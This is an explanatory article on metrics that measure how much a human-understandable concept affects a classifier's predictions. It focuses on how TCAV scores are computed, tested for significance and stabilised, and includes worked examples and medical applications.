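# Metrics for how much a concept affects a classifier's predictions: TCAV, CaCE, ConceptSHAP, and smallest sufficient and destroying concepts

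## What it means for a concept to affect a class prediction

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that describes a classifier's predictions in terms people already use, such as stripes, wheels or the tone of a review, instead of pixels or single words. For example, if a network classifies a photograph as "zebra", someone who relies on the network may want to know how much the stripes affected the prediction. Researchers have proposed several metrics for this, which produce either a number or a short list of concepts. The metrics covered here are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it.

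The older way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which marks how strongly each pixel influences the output. People still have to guess which property of the marked pixels matters. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people guess. The researchers trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, then showed 50 people saliency maps and asked how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. Participants answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

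### Splitting the network in two

A neural network computes in layers, so it can be split at any layer into two functions. The first, *f*, maps an input *x* to that layer's activations, a vector of numbers *f*(*x*). The second, *h*, maps the activations to logits, the raw scores for each class before conversion to probabilities. The logit of class *k* is therefore *h*ₖ(*f*(*x*)). *E-TCAV* (2026) points out that the split is arbitrary and need not fall where engineers usually separate a "feature extractor" from a "classifier".

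*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using VGG-16, an image network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. At its fifth convolution layer, the activations form a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each, or 25,088 numbers in all. Each position responds to a square of 164 by 164 pixels. The depth of the chosen layer affects which concepts are likely to be found there. Kim and colleagues could use the activations at every depth of a network to tell colours apart, but their accuracy for objects and people improved in the later layers.

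### Concepts and their directions

A concept is a human-understandable property of an input. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, distinguish several kinds, of which two occur in post-hoc explanation: attributes that people define in advance, and clusters of similar samples that an algorithm finds. (The survey also covers prototypes and textual descriptions, but these belong to models that their designers build around concepts from the start.)

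To define a concept by hand, an analyst collects examples of it, such as photographs of striped shirts, awnings and animals for stripes. The examples can be few and need not come from the network's training data. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

Alternatively, an algorithm can propose the concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which starts from about 50 images of one class. ACE cuts each image into segments at three resolutions, resizes each segment to the network's input size and runs it through the network. It then clusters segments with similar activations and discards outliers. For the class "zebra", a cluster of striped-hide patches would serve as a concept, although nobody had named it beforehand. When 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six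 images, they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled ones. This suggests that the clusters look coherent to people, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them.

Most of the scores also need a representation of the concept inside the network, usually a direction in activation space. Running photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through *f* produces two clouds of points in that space. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the clouds and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing toward the striped examples. They call this vector a concept activation vector, or CAV. *ConEx* (2026) uses a simpler method, taking the difference between the means of the two clouds. The inner product of an input's activations with the CAV serves as a measure of how striped the input is.

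The method depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. If the striped examples do not lie on one side of a plane, no single direction will represent them well. Another difficulty is that the best direction for reading a concept from the activations can differ from the direction along which the network writes it into them, a distinction made in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025). The reading direction helps to locate stripes in an image, but it does not show whether the rest of the network responds to them.

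### Encoded, associated and used

"Stripes matter for zebra" can mean three things. The first is that the network's activations encode stripes, so a simple classifier can detect them from the activations. The second is that stripes are associated with the class, so images the network labels "zebra" usually contain them. The third is that the network uses stripes, so the zebra logit would change if the stripes changed and everything else stayed the same. Only the third means that stripes affect the prediction, and neither of the first two implies it.

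Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that language models can encode information they don't use. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, every training sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A separate classifier could still predict the tense of new sentences from the models' activations with up to 82.8% accuracy, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. Models trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text did about as well (82.9% against 82.8% for one architecture). Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. With random initial word vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance.

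The natural remedy is to remove the information and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues did this by erasing a linguistic property from a model's activations. They found that how easily a property could be read from the activations did not correlate with its importance for the task.

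A concept can be associated with a prediction even if the classifier doesn't use it, because the concept occurs together with something else that drives the prediction. This is called confounding. If most zebra photographs in a collection also show dry grass, grass may come out as important for "zebra" even in a network that ignores it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained a network to classify the single bar in each image, which was red or green, as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only the bar's colour. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

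The direction itself is probably the cause. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) observe in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that when two properties are correlated in the data, the concept vectors estimated for them may lie close to each other. A push towards "green" is then partly a push towards "vertical", which the network does respond to.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond toy images. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs, then tested it on images to which they had added an artificial microscope lens, mostly in the melanoma class. The classifier had never seen the lens in training. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test images rose, so did the importance that a linear probe (a classifier trained to read a concept from activations) assigned to the lens, up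 to 12% of the total over nine artefacts and nine classes. The scores based on CAVs also stayed high. The researchers' own method, which divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class label together, put the lens below 1% in the last two layers. The lens may still have had some effect, since a network can react to an object it was not trained on. But the network was the same in every test and only the test images changed, so the rising score cannot reflect a rising reliance on the lens.

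### Five questions about stripes

The five main scores ask different questions about the stripes and the zebra:

- TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors): in what fraction of zebra photographs does a small push of the activations towards stripes raise the zebra logit?
- Causal concept effect (CaCE): how much does the network's output change on average when someone adds stripes to an image or takes them away, and keeps everything else fixed?
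- ConceptSHAP: how much do stripes contribute to a set of concepts from which one can reproduce the network's predictions?
- Smallest sufficient concepts (SSC): which few concepts are enough for the network to answer "zebra" when the image shows nothing else?
- Smallest destroying concepts (SDC): which few concepts must disappear before the network stops answering "zebra"?

Some of these metrics resemble methods for scoring input features. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues relate TCAV to the gradient, CaCE to leaving a feature out, and ConceptSHAP to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

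Different metrics can give different answers about whether a concept is important, without any of them being wrong. For example, a network might predict "zebra" whenever it detects either stripes or a short upright mane. Stripes alone are then a sufficient set. But removing the stripes from a photograph that also shows the mane doesn't change the prediction, so the smallest destroying set contains both concepts, and the causal effect of stripes in such photographs is close to zero.

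The scores also differ in what they demand of the person who computes them.

| Score | Concept examples or labels | Gradients | A way to edit inputs | A full concept set | A way to mask regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Examples of the concept, plus random inputs | Yes | No | No | No |
| CaCE | Labels, if a generative model makes the edits | No | Yes | No | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Examples, or concepts found automatically | Yes, to fit a map from concept scores back to activations | No | Yes | No |
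| SSC | A concept for each region of the image | Only if TCAV ranks the concepts | Only masking | Yes | Yes |
| SDC | A concept for each region of the image | Only if TCAV ranks the concepts | Only masking | Yes | Yes |

Some of the requirements in the table are harder to meet than they look. It is difficult to add stripes to a horse without changing its pose, the light or the background, and a poor edit changes more than the stripes. Masking is easy, but an image with a grey hole in it may resemble nothing in the training data, and the network may fail because of the hole. CaCE doesn't require gradients or activations, so someone who can only query the classifier can still measure it.

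### One photograph or the whole class

A local score measures how much a concept contributed to one prediction, such as the effect of the stripes in a particular photograph on the classifier's answer. A global score summarises the concept's effect across a class or the whole model. Poeta and colleagues classify TCAV, CaCE and the method behind ConceptSHAP as global. SSC and SDC began as local measures for sets of pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues extended them to concepts and classes.

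Global scores are usually computed from local quantities, and this loses information. TCAV counts the images in which a push toward the concept raises the logit, but ignores the size of the increase. CaCE is an average, so a concept that raises the output for half the images and lowers it equally for the rest has an effect of zero. Pooling images also allows confounding. Goyal and colleagues note that the pixels of a single image fully determine the output, and that correlations between concepts only matter when generalising over many images.

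A different risk with local scores is mistaking the amount of a concept in an image for its importance. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain the difference for models that compute each class score as a weighted sum of concept values. The weight is the concept's global importance for the class, and its local importance is the weight multiplied by the concept's value in the image. A photograph of a deckchair may have a high value for stripes, but this adds nothing to the score of a class whose weight for stripes is zero.

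### Effect on the prediction and quality of the concept

Poeta and colleagues divide the metrics in this field into two families, one of which measures how concepts contribute to the output. This family includes the five scores above and measures of how well a whole set of concepts supports the task. One such measure is completeness, the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that can be recovered from the concept scores alone. Poeta and colleagues also caution that scores of a concept's effect often assume linear or independent relationships between concepts and predictions, which may not hold.

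The other family measures the quality of the concepts themselves. Some of its metrics show whether a concept covers one class or several. Others measure how much the region that activates a unit of the network overlaps with the region where people marked the concept, or how often predicted concepts agree with human labels.

A high score in one family does not make up for a low score in the other. TCAV measures the influence of a direction that someone has labelled "stripes", but if the example photographs were mostly of animals, the direction may represent fur. Aysel and colleagues looked for such failures in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which classify images using their projections onto CAVs. On a standard set of bird photographs, the concepts these models ranked as most important were often absent from the image. When a concept was present, its activation map often covered the entire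 bird or the wrong part of it.

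## Computing and testing a TCAV score

TCAV uses the direction that represents a concept to compute a score between 0 and 1 for one class. The analyst trains only a small linear classifier, usually many times.

### From example images to a direction

*TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, tests whether stripes affect the class "zebra". It uses 120 photographs of striped things and sets of 120 random photographs as counterexamples. Many concepts have fewer examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives an average of about 50 per concept for Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images.

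The CAV comes from a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two sets. The original TCAV code uses a linear support vector machine by default, and logistic regression is also common. The analyst then scales the vector to length 1.

A classifier produces such a vector even when it has learned nothing, so the analyst should check the classifier's accuracy on examples not used to train it. *TPCAV*, which adapts the method to genomics models, uses the F-score, which combines precision and recall. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) kept only CAVs with at least 90% test accuracy in its study of how CAVs behave.

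The same researchers found that the choice of counterexamples also matters. They trained CAVs for medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels in a skin lesion, on a network that detects melanoma. The classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy with random skin images as counterexamples, and 60–75% with images in which experts had marked the concept as absent. But with the expert-marked images, the CAVs for regular and irregular versions of a structure were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because they shared counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores, even though many of the scores agreed across layers and looked medically plausible.

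Another check is to sort images by how similar their activations are to the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes this way using a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar were all pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV partly represented suits and ties.

### From a direction to a score

The next step is to measure how the zebra logit responds when the activations of a zebra photograph move slightly along the CAV. This is the conceptual sensitivity, a directional derivative:

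*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*ₖ(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*ₖ(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *v* is the CAV and ∇*h*ₖ is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the layer's activations. There is no need to compute the limit directly, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and its dot product with the CAV is the sensitivity.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs, *X*ₖ, for which the sensitivity is positive:

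TCAV = (number of *x* in *X*ₖ with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of *x* in *X*ₖ)

In a made-up example, a layer has only two activations, the stripes CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and there are ten zebra photographs. For the first photograph the gradient is (2, −1), so the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.40 | Yes |
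| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.40 | Yes |
| 3 | (3, −2) | 0.20 | Yes |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 1.00 | Yes |
| 5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.30 | Yes |
| 6 | (4, −3) | 0.00 | No |
| 7 | (−2, 1) | −0.40 | No |
| 8 | (−3, −4) | −5.00 | No |
| 9 | (0, 1) | 0.80 | Yes |
| 10 | (2, −1.4) | 0.08 | Yes |

Seven of the ten sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.7.

In the Captum tutorial, the score for stripes was higher. The tutorial uses 50 zebra photographs, three layers of the image network GoogLeNet and two sets of random images. In every combination, 49 or 50 of the 50 sensitivities were positive. (The tutorial replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the photograph, so its figures are a close variant of the original score.)

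### Reading 0, 0.5 and 1

A score of 1 means that a small push toward stripes raises the zebra logit for every zebra photograph, and a score of 0 means that it does so for none. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes values near 1 as a predominantly positive influence, values near 0.5 as neutral, and values near 0 as predominantly negative.

A score of 0.02 can be as strong a result as 0.98, with the concept counting against the class. An irrelevant concept should score about 0.5, so a low score is not a sign that the concept is unimportant. A concept can also score 0.5 if it strongly raises the logit for half of the photographs and strongly lowers it for the other half. Only the individual sensitivities can distinguish such a concept from an irrelevant one.

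The score also doesn't measure how many zebra photographs contain stripes or how much stripes contribute to the prediction. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that stripes account for 70% of the prediction.

### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Testing "brown hair" and "black hair" separately may give two high scores only because both directions point toward hair. Kim and colleagues propose relative TCAV, which replaces the random counterexamples with examples of a competing concept. A classifier trained to separate brown hair from black hair gives a direction along which mainly the colour changes. With more than two concepts, the counterexamples for each are the examples of all the others, so stripes are compared with dots and meshes.

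Kim and colleagues used relative scores in many of their experiments. For the class "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the other concepts. This agreed with earlier work in which an image generated to activate a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

A relative TCAV score measures only the contrast between two concepts. Swapping the concepts reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.9 for stripes against dots means 0.1 for dots against stripes, if no sensitivity is exactly zero. The 0.9 could arise because stripes raise the network's zebra output, or because dots lower it and stripes have no effect.

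### Choosing a layer

The analyst also has to choose the layer at which to split the network. Kim and colleagues computed scores for all layers of GoogLeNet and for the last three of Inception V3, another image network. They take scores from layers close to the output to reflect a more direct influence on the prediction. For the class "ping-pong ball", the signal of a race concept grew stronger toward the output, while the stripes concept influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

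Nicolson and colleagues prefer later layers because these layers should contain less information irrelevant to the output and can represent more complex concepts. They still recommend testing several, because their results can conflict. In a network trained on synthetic images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in another. Linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so poor CAVs are an unlikely explanation. In ResNet-50, a common image network, stripes appeared to raise the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" when tested in a late layer, but to have no effect when tested in earlier layers.

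The last layers are a special case in many image networks, which end with an average over positions followed by one linear step. From the last convolutional layer onward, *h*ₖ(*a*) = *w*·*a* + *b* for activations *a*, so the gradient is *w* and the sensitivity is *w*·*v* for every photograph. *E-TCAV* states as a theorem that the score is then 1 if *w*·*v* is positive and 0 otherwise, whatever the class images show. If an analyst averages such scores over many retrained CAVs and gets 0.8, the figure means that 80% of the CAVs had a positive *w*·*v*, not that 80% of the zebra photographs had positive sensitivity.

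In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran Captum's TCAV with its default settings on 13 skin-image classifiers. They found that 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1, which they attribute to this property of the last layers. Nicolson and colleagues avoid the problem by skipping any layer followed only by linear steps.

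*E-TCAV* instead uses the property as a shortcut, replacing a backward pass for every image with a single dot product. To test whether the last layer can substitute for earlier ones, it defines agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores. Agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 up to four layers back. That may be enough for quick screening, but an agreement of 0.75 means an average difference of 0.25, which is the gap between a neutral score of 0.5 and a fairly high 0.75.

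### Testing the score against chance

Even a random set of photographs yields a CAV and a score. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the linear classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random images. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores, with a score of 0.5 as the null hypothesis. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model* that a score of 0.5 means half of the class's inputs have a positive sensitivity and half have a negative or zero one.

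Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set that number to two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. That threshold is lenient for someone who screens many concepts. Testing 16 concepts in four layers takes 64 tests, which would produce between one and two false positives on average even if none of the concepts mattered.

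The test filters out some spurious results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

Later researchers have changed the procedure. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained to separate one random set from another. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and a threshold of 0.01. The random scores usually average close to 0.5 because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns every positive sensitivity into a negative one. If some sensitivities are exactly zero, the average drops below 0.5, and comparing a concept's scores with those of random CAVs is fairer than comparing them with 0.5.

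Madsen and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that reads brain recordings, using 50 random sets. Their scores clearly violated the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution, so they switched to the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks.

The Captum tutorial uses a weaker version of the control. It compares the scores for stripes with the scores for the random images from the same four classifiers. In its printed results, the two scores always add up to 1, such as 0.98 and 0.02, so the random-image scores add no information. Treating the two groups as independent makes the t statistic about 1.4 times as large as it would be if the stripes scores were tested against 0.5.

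### What a significant score means

In all these tests, the sample size is the number of retrainings, which the analyst chooses, not the number of zebra photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau confirm that the variance of the average score is inversely proportional to the number of retrainings. With enough retrainings, the test will therefore detect even a tiny deviation from 0.5.

For example, suppose the scores average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. With 10 runs, the standard error is 0.032 and the p-value is about 0.54. With 500 runs, the standard error is 0.0045 and the p-value is about 0.00001, even though the network, the concept, and the deviation of 0.02 from 0.5 are the same. A significant result shows that the deviation is reproducible, but the reader has to look at the score itself to see whether the deviation is large.

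Very few runs create the opposite problem. The sample call in Kim and colleagues' official code runs two random experiments, which is enough to try out the software. But a t-test on two scores would need a t statistic above 25 to pass the corrected threshold. "Not significant" therefore means little with so few runs, and a report of a TCAV score should always give the number of retrainings.

A meaningless concept set can also pass the test, because analysts usually draw new random images for each run but keep the same concept images. If the "concept" is a set of 50 arbitrary photographs, their average activations will differ a little by chance from those of other photographs, and this difference will be present in every CAV. The scores can then settle slightly above or below 0.5, which can be enough to pass. An analyst can check for this by treating several arbitrary sets as concepts and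 measuring how far their scores are from 0.5. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends adding negative-control concepts, trying several concept sets and layers, and using held-out examples from different sites or scanners. Whether the concept set is sound is a separate question from how much the scores vary between runs and which other ways of computing a CAV reduce that variation.

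### Tests with a known answer

To test whether TCAV identifies what a network uses, Kim and colleagues needed networks for which they roughly knew the answer. They built a dataset of three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber) with a caption written into each image. A noise parameter set the probability that the caption was a random word instead of the class name. At 0, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab", and at 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word. They trained four networks at different noise levels, and each could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

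The researchers then tested the networks on images without captions to get an approximate ground truth. If accuracy stayed high, the network could use the picture, and if it dropped, the network had depended on the caption. For the TCAV scores, they made one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled.

The scores followed the ground truth closely in the two classes for which Kim and colleagues report results. For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the picture had a higher TCAV score than the caption at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score both rose as the captions became less reliable.

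This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two very different concepts, but weaker evidence that the values of the scores are accurate. Accuracy without captions measures whether the picture is enough for a correct answer, but a network that does well without captions could still change its answer when a misleading one is added. The experiment also covers only four networks, and real concepts are rarely as easy to separate as a photograph and a printed word.

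The study of saliency maps described earlier, in which participants did little better than chance, used two of these networks. Each participant saw two types of map for three classes, all from one network, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The study is a strong argument against relying on those maps for this question. But the participants never saw TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that people would interpret the scores correctly.

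### The eye disease model

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors look for particular signs at each grade, such as microaneurysms or the scars left by laser treatment.

For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one, which the researchers took as agreement with medical knowledge. But by definition, an irrelevant sign should score about 0.5 or fail the significance test. A score well below 0.5 would mean that the sign makes a grade 4 prediction less likely.

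The results for grade 1 were more useful. A type of aneurysm characteristic of grade 2 had a relatively high score for grade 1, which didn't match the doctors' criteria. The network also often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1. The medical expert who worked with the researchers said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on these aneurysms for grade 1. TCAV thus suggested a plausible cause for a known error, but it remains a hypothesis because Kim and colleagues did not change the network to see whether the error disappeared.

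### Limits that follow from the definition

TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity. In the worked example, photograph 10, with a sensitivity of 0.08, counts as much as photograph 2, with 1.40. Photograph 8 has a sensitivity of −5.00, which is larger in magnitude than all the positive sensitivities combined. The TCAV score is 0.7, but the average sensitivity is −0.12, so a push toward stripes lowers the zebra logit on average. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes magnitude, and Captum reports one alongside the count. Magnitudes depend on the length of the CAV and the scale of the logits, so they need rescaling before they can be compared between networks.

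A TCAV score leaves out the size of a concept's effect, so a network that barely responds to any image can still have high scores. Rahman and colleagues found this in one classifier, which they trained on shuffled melanoma labels so that it had nothing real to learn. Its logits had a standard deviation of 0.12 across images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real melanoma classifiers. Yet its largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical largest effect in the real classifiers. When the researchers instead measured how much the logit changed as they altered a concept in generated images, the corresponding figure was 2%, or 47% after correcting for the different spread of the logits.

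A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive. In the worked example, reversing the CAV gives a score of 0.2 rather than the 0.3 a symmetrical measure would give, because photograph 6 has zero sensitivity and so isn't counted as positive in either direction. If most sensitivities are zero, the score is close to 0. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, a concept with no influence can therefore get the same score as one with a negative influence.

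The derivative also measures only the effect of a very small change in the activations. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripes up to some level and then stays flat, and nearly all zebra photographs are above that level. Adding stripes to those photographs would not change the logit, so the score would be close to 0, even if removing the stripes would stop the network from predicting "zebra". For the same reason, TCAV can be misleading about concepts that matter only in combination, as when a class depends on having exactly one of two concepts.

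The score also depends on only one logit, while the prediction depends on all of them. If a push toward stripes raises the zebra logit by 0.1 and the tiger logit by 0.3, TCAV counts the photograph in favour of stripes, although the odds of "zebra" against "tiger" have fallen. Since the CAV comes from whatever distinguishes the example images, a confounded concept can also get a high score, as colour did in the experiment with red and green bars. Retraining the CAV more times doesn't help with any of these problems.

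### Two recent uses in medicine

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) used TCAV to check whether a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal relied on medically relevant features. They tested two concepts, polyps and surgical instruments, with 20 pairs of example sets. The score for polyps was 1 in every run for the abnormal class and averaged 0 for the normal class. The scores for instruments were not significant, which the researchers considered reassuring because instruments appear in both kinds of image and should not decide the diagnosis.

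The result for polyps is as clear as a TCAV result can be, although a layer followed only by linear steps would also produce only scores of 0 and 1. The result for instruments is less certain. The team also grouped predictions by the internal features behind them, and found that the network did use the endoscope's insertion tube, or the small inset picture of its position, when classifying some images as normal. A concept that fails the TCAV test may still affect predictions, particularly if its effect differs from image to image or the examples don't include the relevant version of it.

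Storås and colleagues showed the explanations to five gastroenterologists. Three had a positive impression of the TCAV scores and two had a negative one. One thought the scores were useful for checking whether the model responds to the right patterns, while another found they contained too little information. The researchers concluded that none of the explanation methods they tried was ready for clinical use, but that the methods could help developers.

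Rahman and colleagues tested whether TCAV could be trusted for melanoma classifiers. They trained 16 control networks, each to detect one known concept, such as regression structures (signs that part of a lesion has faded). To prevent the networks from relying on other concepts, they paired images that differed in the target concept but were similar in the other six. TCAV passed if the target concept had the highest average score and differed significantly from random CAVs in at least six of eight settings.

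It found the target in 11 of the 16 networks. It failed on one of the 12 convolutional networks and on all four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Captum's version, with default settings, found none of the three targets the researchers tried it on. Editing the concept in generated images identified all 16 targets. So did a simple regression of the logit on concept scores, although the matched training images made the task easier for the regression. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's weak performance to the last-layer problem and limit their conclusions to the implementations and layers they studied. They recommend testing any concept-based explanation on control networks of this kind before using it in the clinic.

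## How stable TCAV scores are and what steadies them

Two analysts can get different TCAV scores for the same network and the same photographs of stripes, because each draws a different set of random counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so a concept that seems to favour the class in one report looks neutral in another. Repeating the procedure exposes this kind of error, but not errors that recur in every run, which can come from the type of classifier, the layer or the concept photographs.

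### Random counterexamples

Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and studied what happens as the number of random counterexamples, *N*, grows. They define the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its components across runs. For logistic regression, they proved that this variability shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, provided that the random examples surround the average concept example in every direction and a few technical conditions hold. The variance of a single photograph's sensitivity shrinks at the same rate, since the sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient.

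They then varied *N* from 10 to 300 on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, and fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to many of the results. The fitted curves for one intermediate layer of ResNet-50 are less uniform than the theorem would suggest. If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/*N*, it would fall 30-fold over this range.

| How the CAV is computed | Variance at *N* = 10 | Variance at *N* = 300 | Reduction |
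|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two means | 0.735 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.126 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.789 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold |

The last row matters because the original TCAV code uses a support vector machine by default. Extra counterexamples probably helped so little because the code fits this classifier by stochastic gradient descent, which adds its own randomness.

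The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling even when the CAV keeps improving. In the same layer of ResNet-50, with logistic regression, the fitted curve levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is tolerable for most purposes. For one layer of a classifier that judges the sentiment of film reviews, it levels off at 0.15. The worst case is the concept "male" in a small network that predicts income from census data. With a support vector machine, the standard deviation levels off at 0.31, so a single run would be almost useless.

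This happens because TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity of one zebra photograph approaches zero as *N* grows. Each run gives an estimate slightly above or below zero, and a larger *N* moves the estimate closer to zero without making either sign more likely. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with sensitivities at or near zero borderline points. All the photographs in a run share one CAV, so borderline photographs can change sign together instead of cancelling out. In the extreme case of a layer followed only by linear steps, a neutral concept would score 0 in about half of the runs and 1 in the others.

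Schnoor and colleagues use a simple model of the effect in which the sensitivity for a fixed input is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/*N*, where μ is the underlying sensitivity and σ measures the noise from the random choice of examples. The probability of a positive sign is then Φ(√*N* μ/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If μ is zero, this probability is 0.5 for every *N*, and the variance of the input's vote is 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

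### Averaging over several batches

Kim and colleagues proposed retraining the CAV and averaging the scores, a remedy known as Multi-TCAV. In the version that both later teams analyse, the analyst divides the available random images into *s* batches, trains one CAV per batch and averages the *s* scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of CAVs, so ten batches reduce it from 0.25 to 0.025 for the neutral input.

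Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs, each with a modest number of counterexamples, to get a stable TCAV score. For uses that depend on the direction itself, such as steering a model's behaviour, they recommend using as many counterexamples as possible in each run. In their experiments, doubling the number of batches made the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

Averaging has a cost, however, because each CAV is less accurate when it comes from fewer images. Under the Gaussian model, the expected vote of an input is Φ(√*n* μ/σ), where *n* is the number of examples per batch. Take an input with μ/σ = 0.1 and a total of 1,000 examples:

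| Batches | Examples per batch | Expected vote | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.004 |

The network and the concept are the same in all three rows, but the average vote moves towards 0.5 as the batches get smaller. The single large batch also has the lowest variance here. Splitting the images makes the votes steadier for borderline inputs but less steady for inputs whose sensitivity is clearly positive or negative. A TCAV score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of counterexamples per run, even if the report gives the number of runs.

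More runs also can't correct for unrepresentative concept photographs if every run uses the same ones. The analyst can see how much the choice of photographs matters by resampling them too, for instance by leaving out a different part of the set in each run.

### A smooth version of the score

Schnoor and colleagues avoid the sudden jump at zero by giving each input a vote that can take any value between 0 and 1:

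α-TCAV = average of Φ(α*S*(*x*)) over the inputs *x* of the class

The parameter α controls how steep the function is. A sensitivity of zero gives a vote of 0.5, and strongly positive or negative sensitivities give votes close to 1 or 0. As α increases, the score approaches ordinary TCAV, except that a sensitivity of exactly zero still counts as half a vote.

Sensitivities differ greatly in size between layers. In ResNet-50, for example, they were around 0.001 in an early layer and 0.01 in a late one. The researchers therefore suggest dividing sensitivities by their root mean square before choosing α, with values between 1 and 3 as a reasonable default. The ten zebra photographs in the previous section's example had a TCAV score of 0.7, which becomes 0.63 with α = 3 and 0.53 with α = 1. The score falls because most of the positive sensitivities were small and now count for less. It stays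 above 0.5, although the average sensitivity is negative, because the photograph with a sensitivity of −5.00 still counts as only one photograph.

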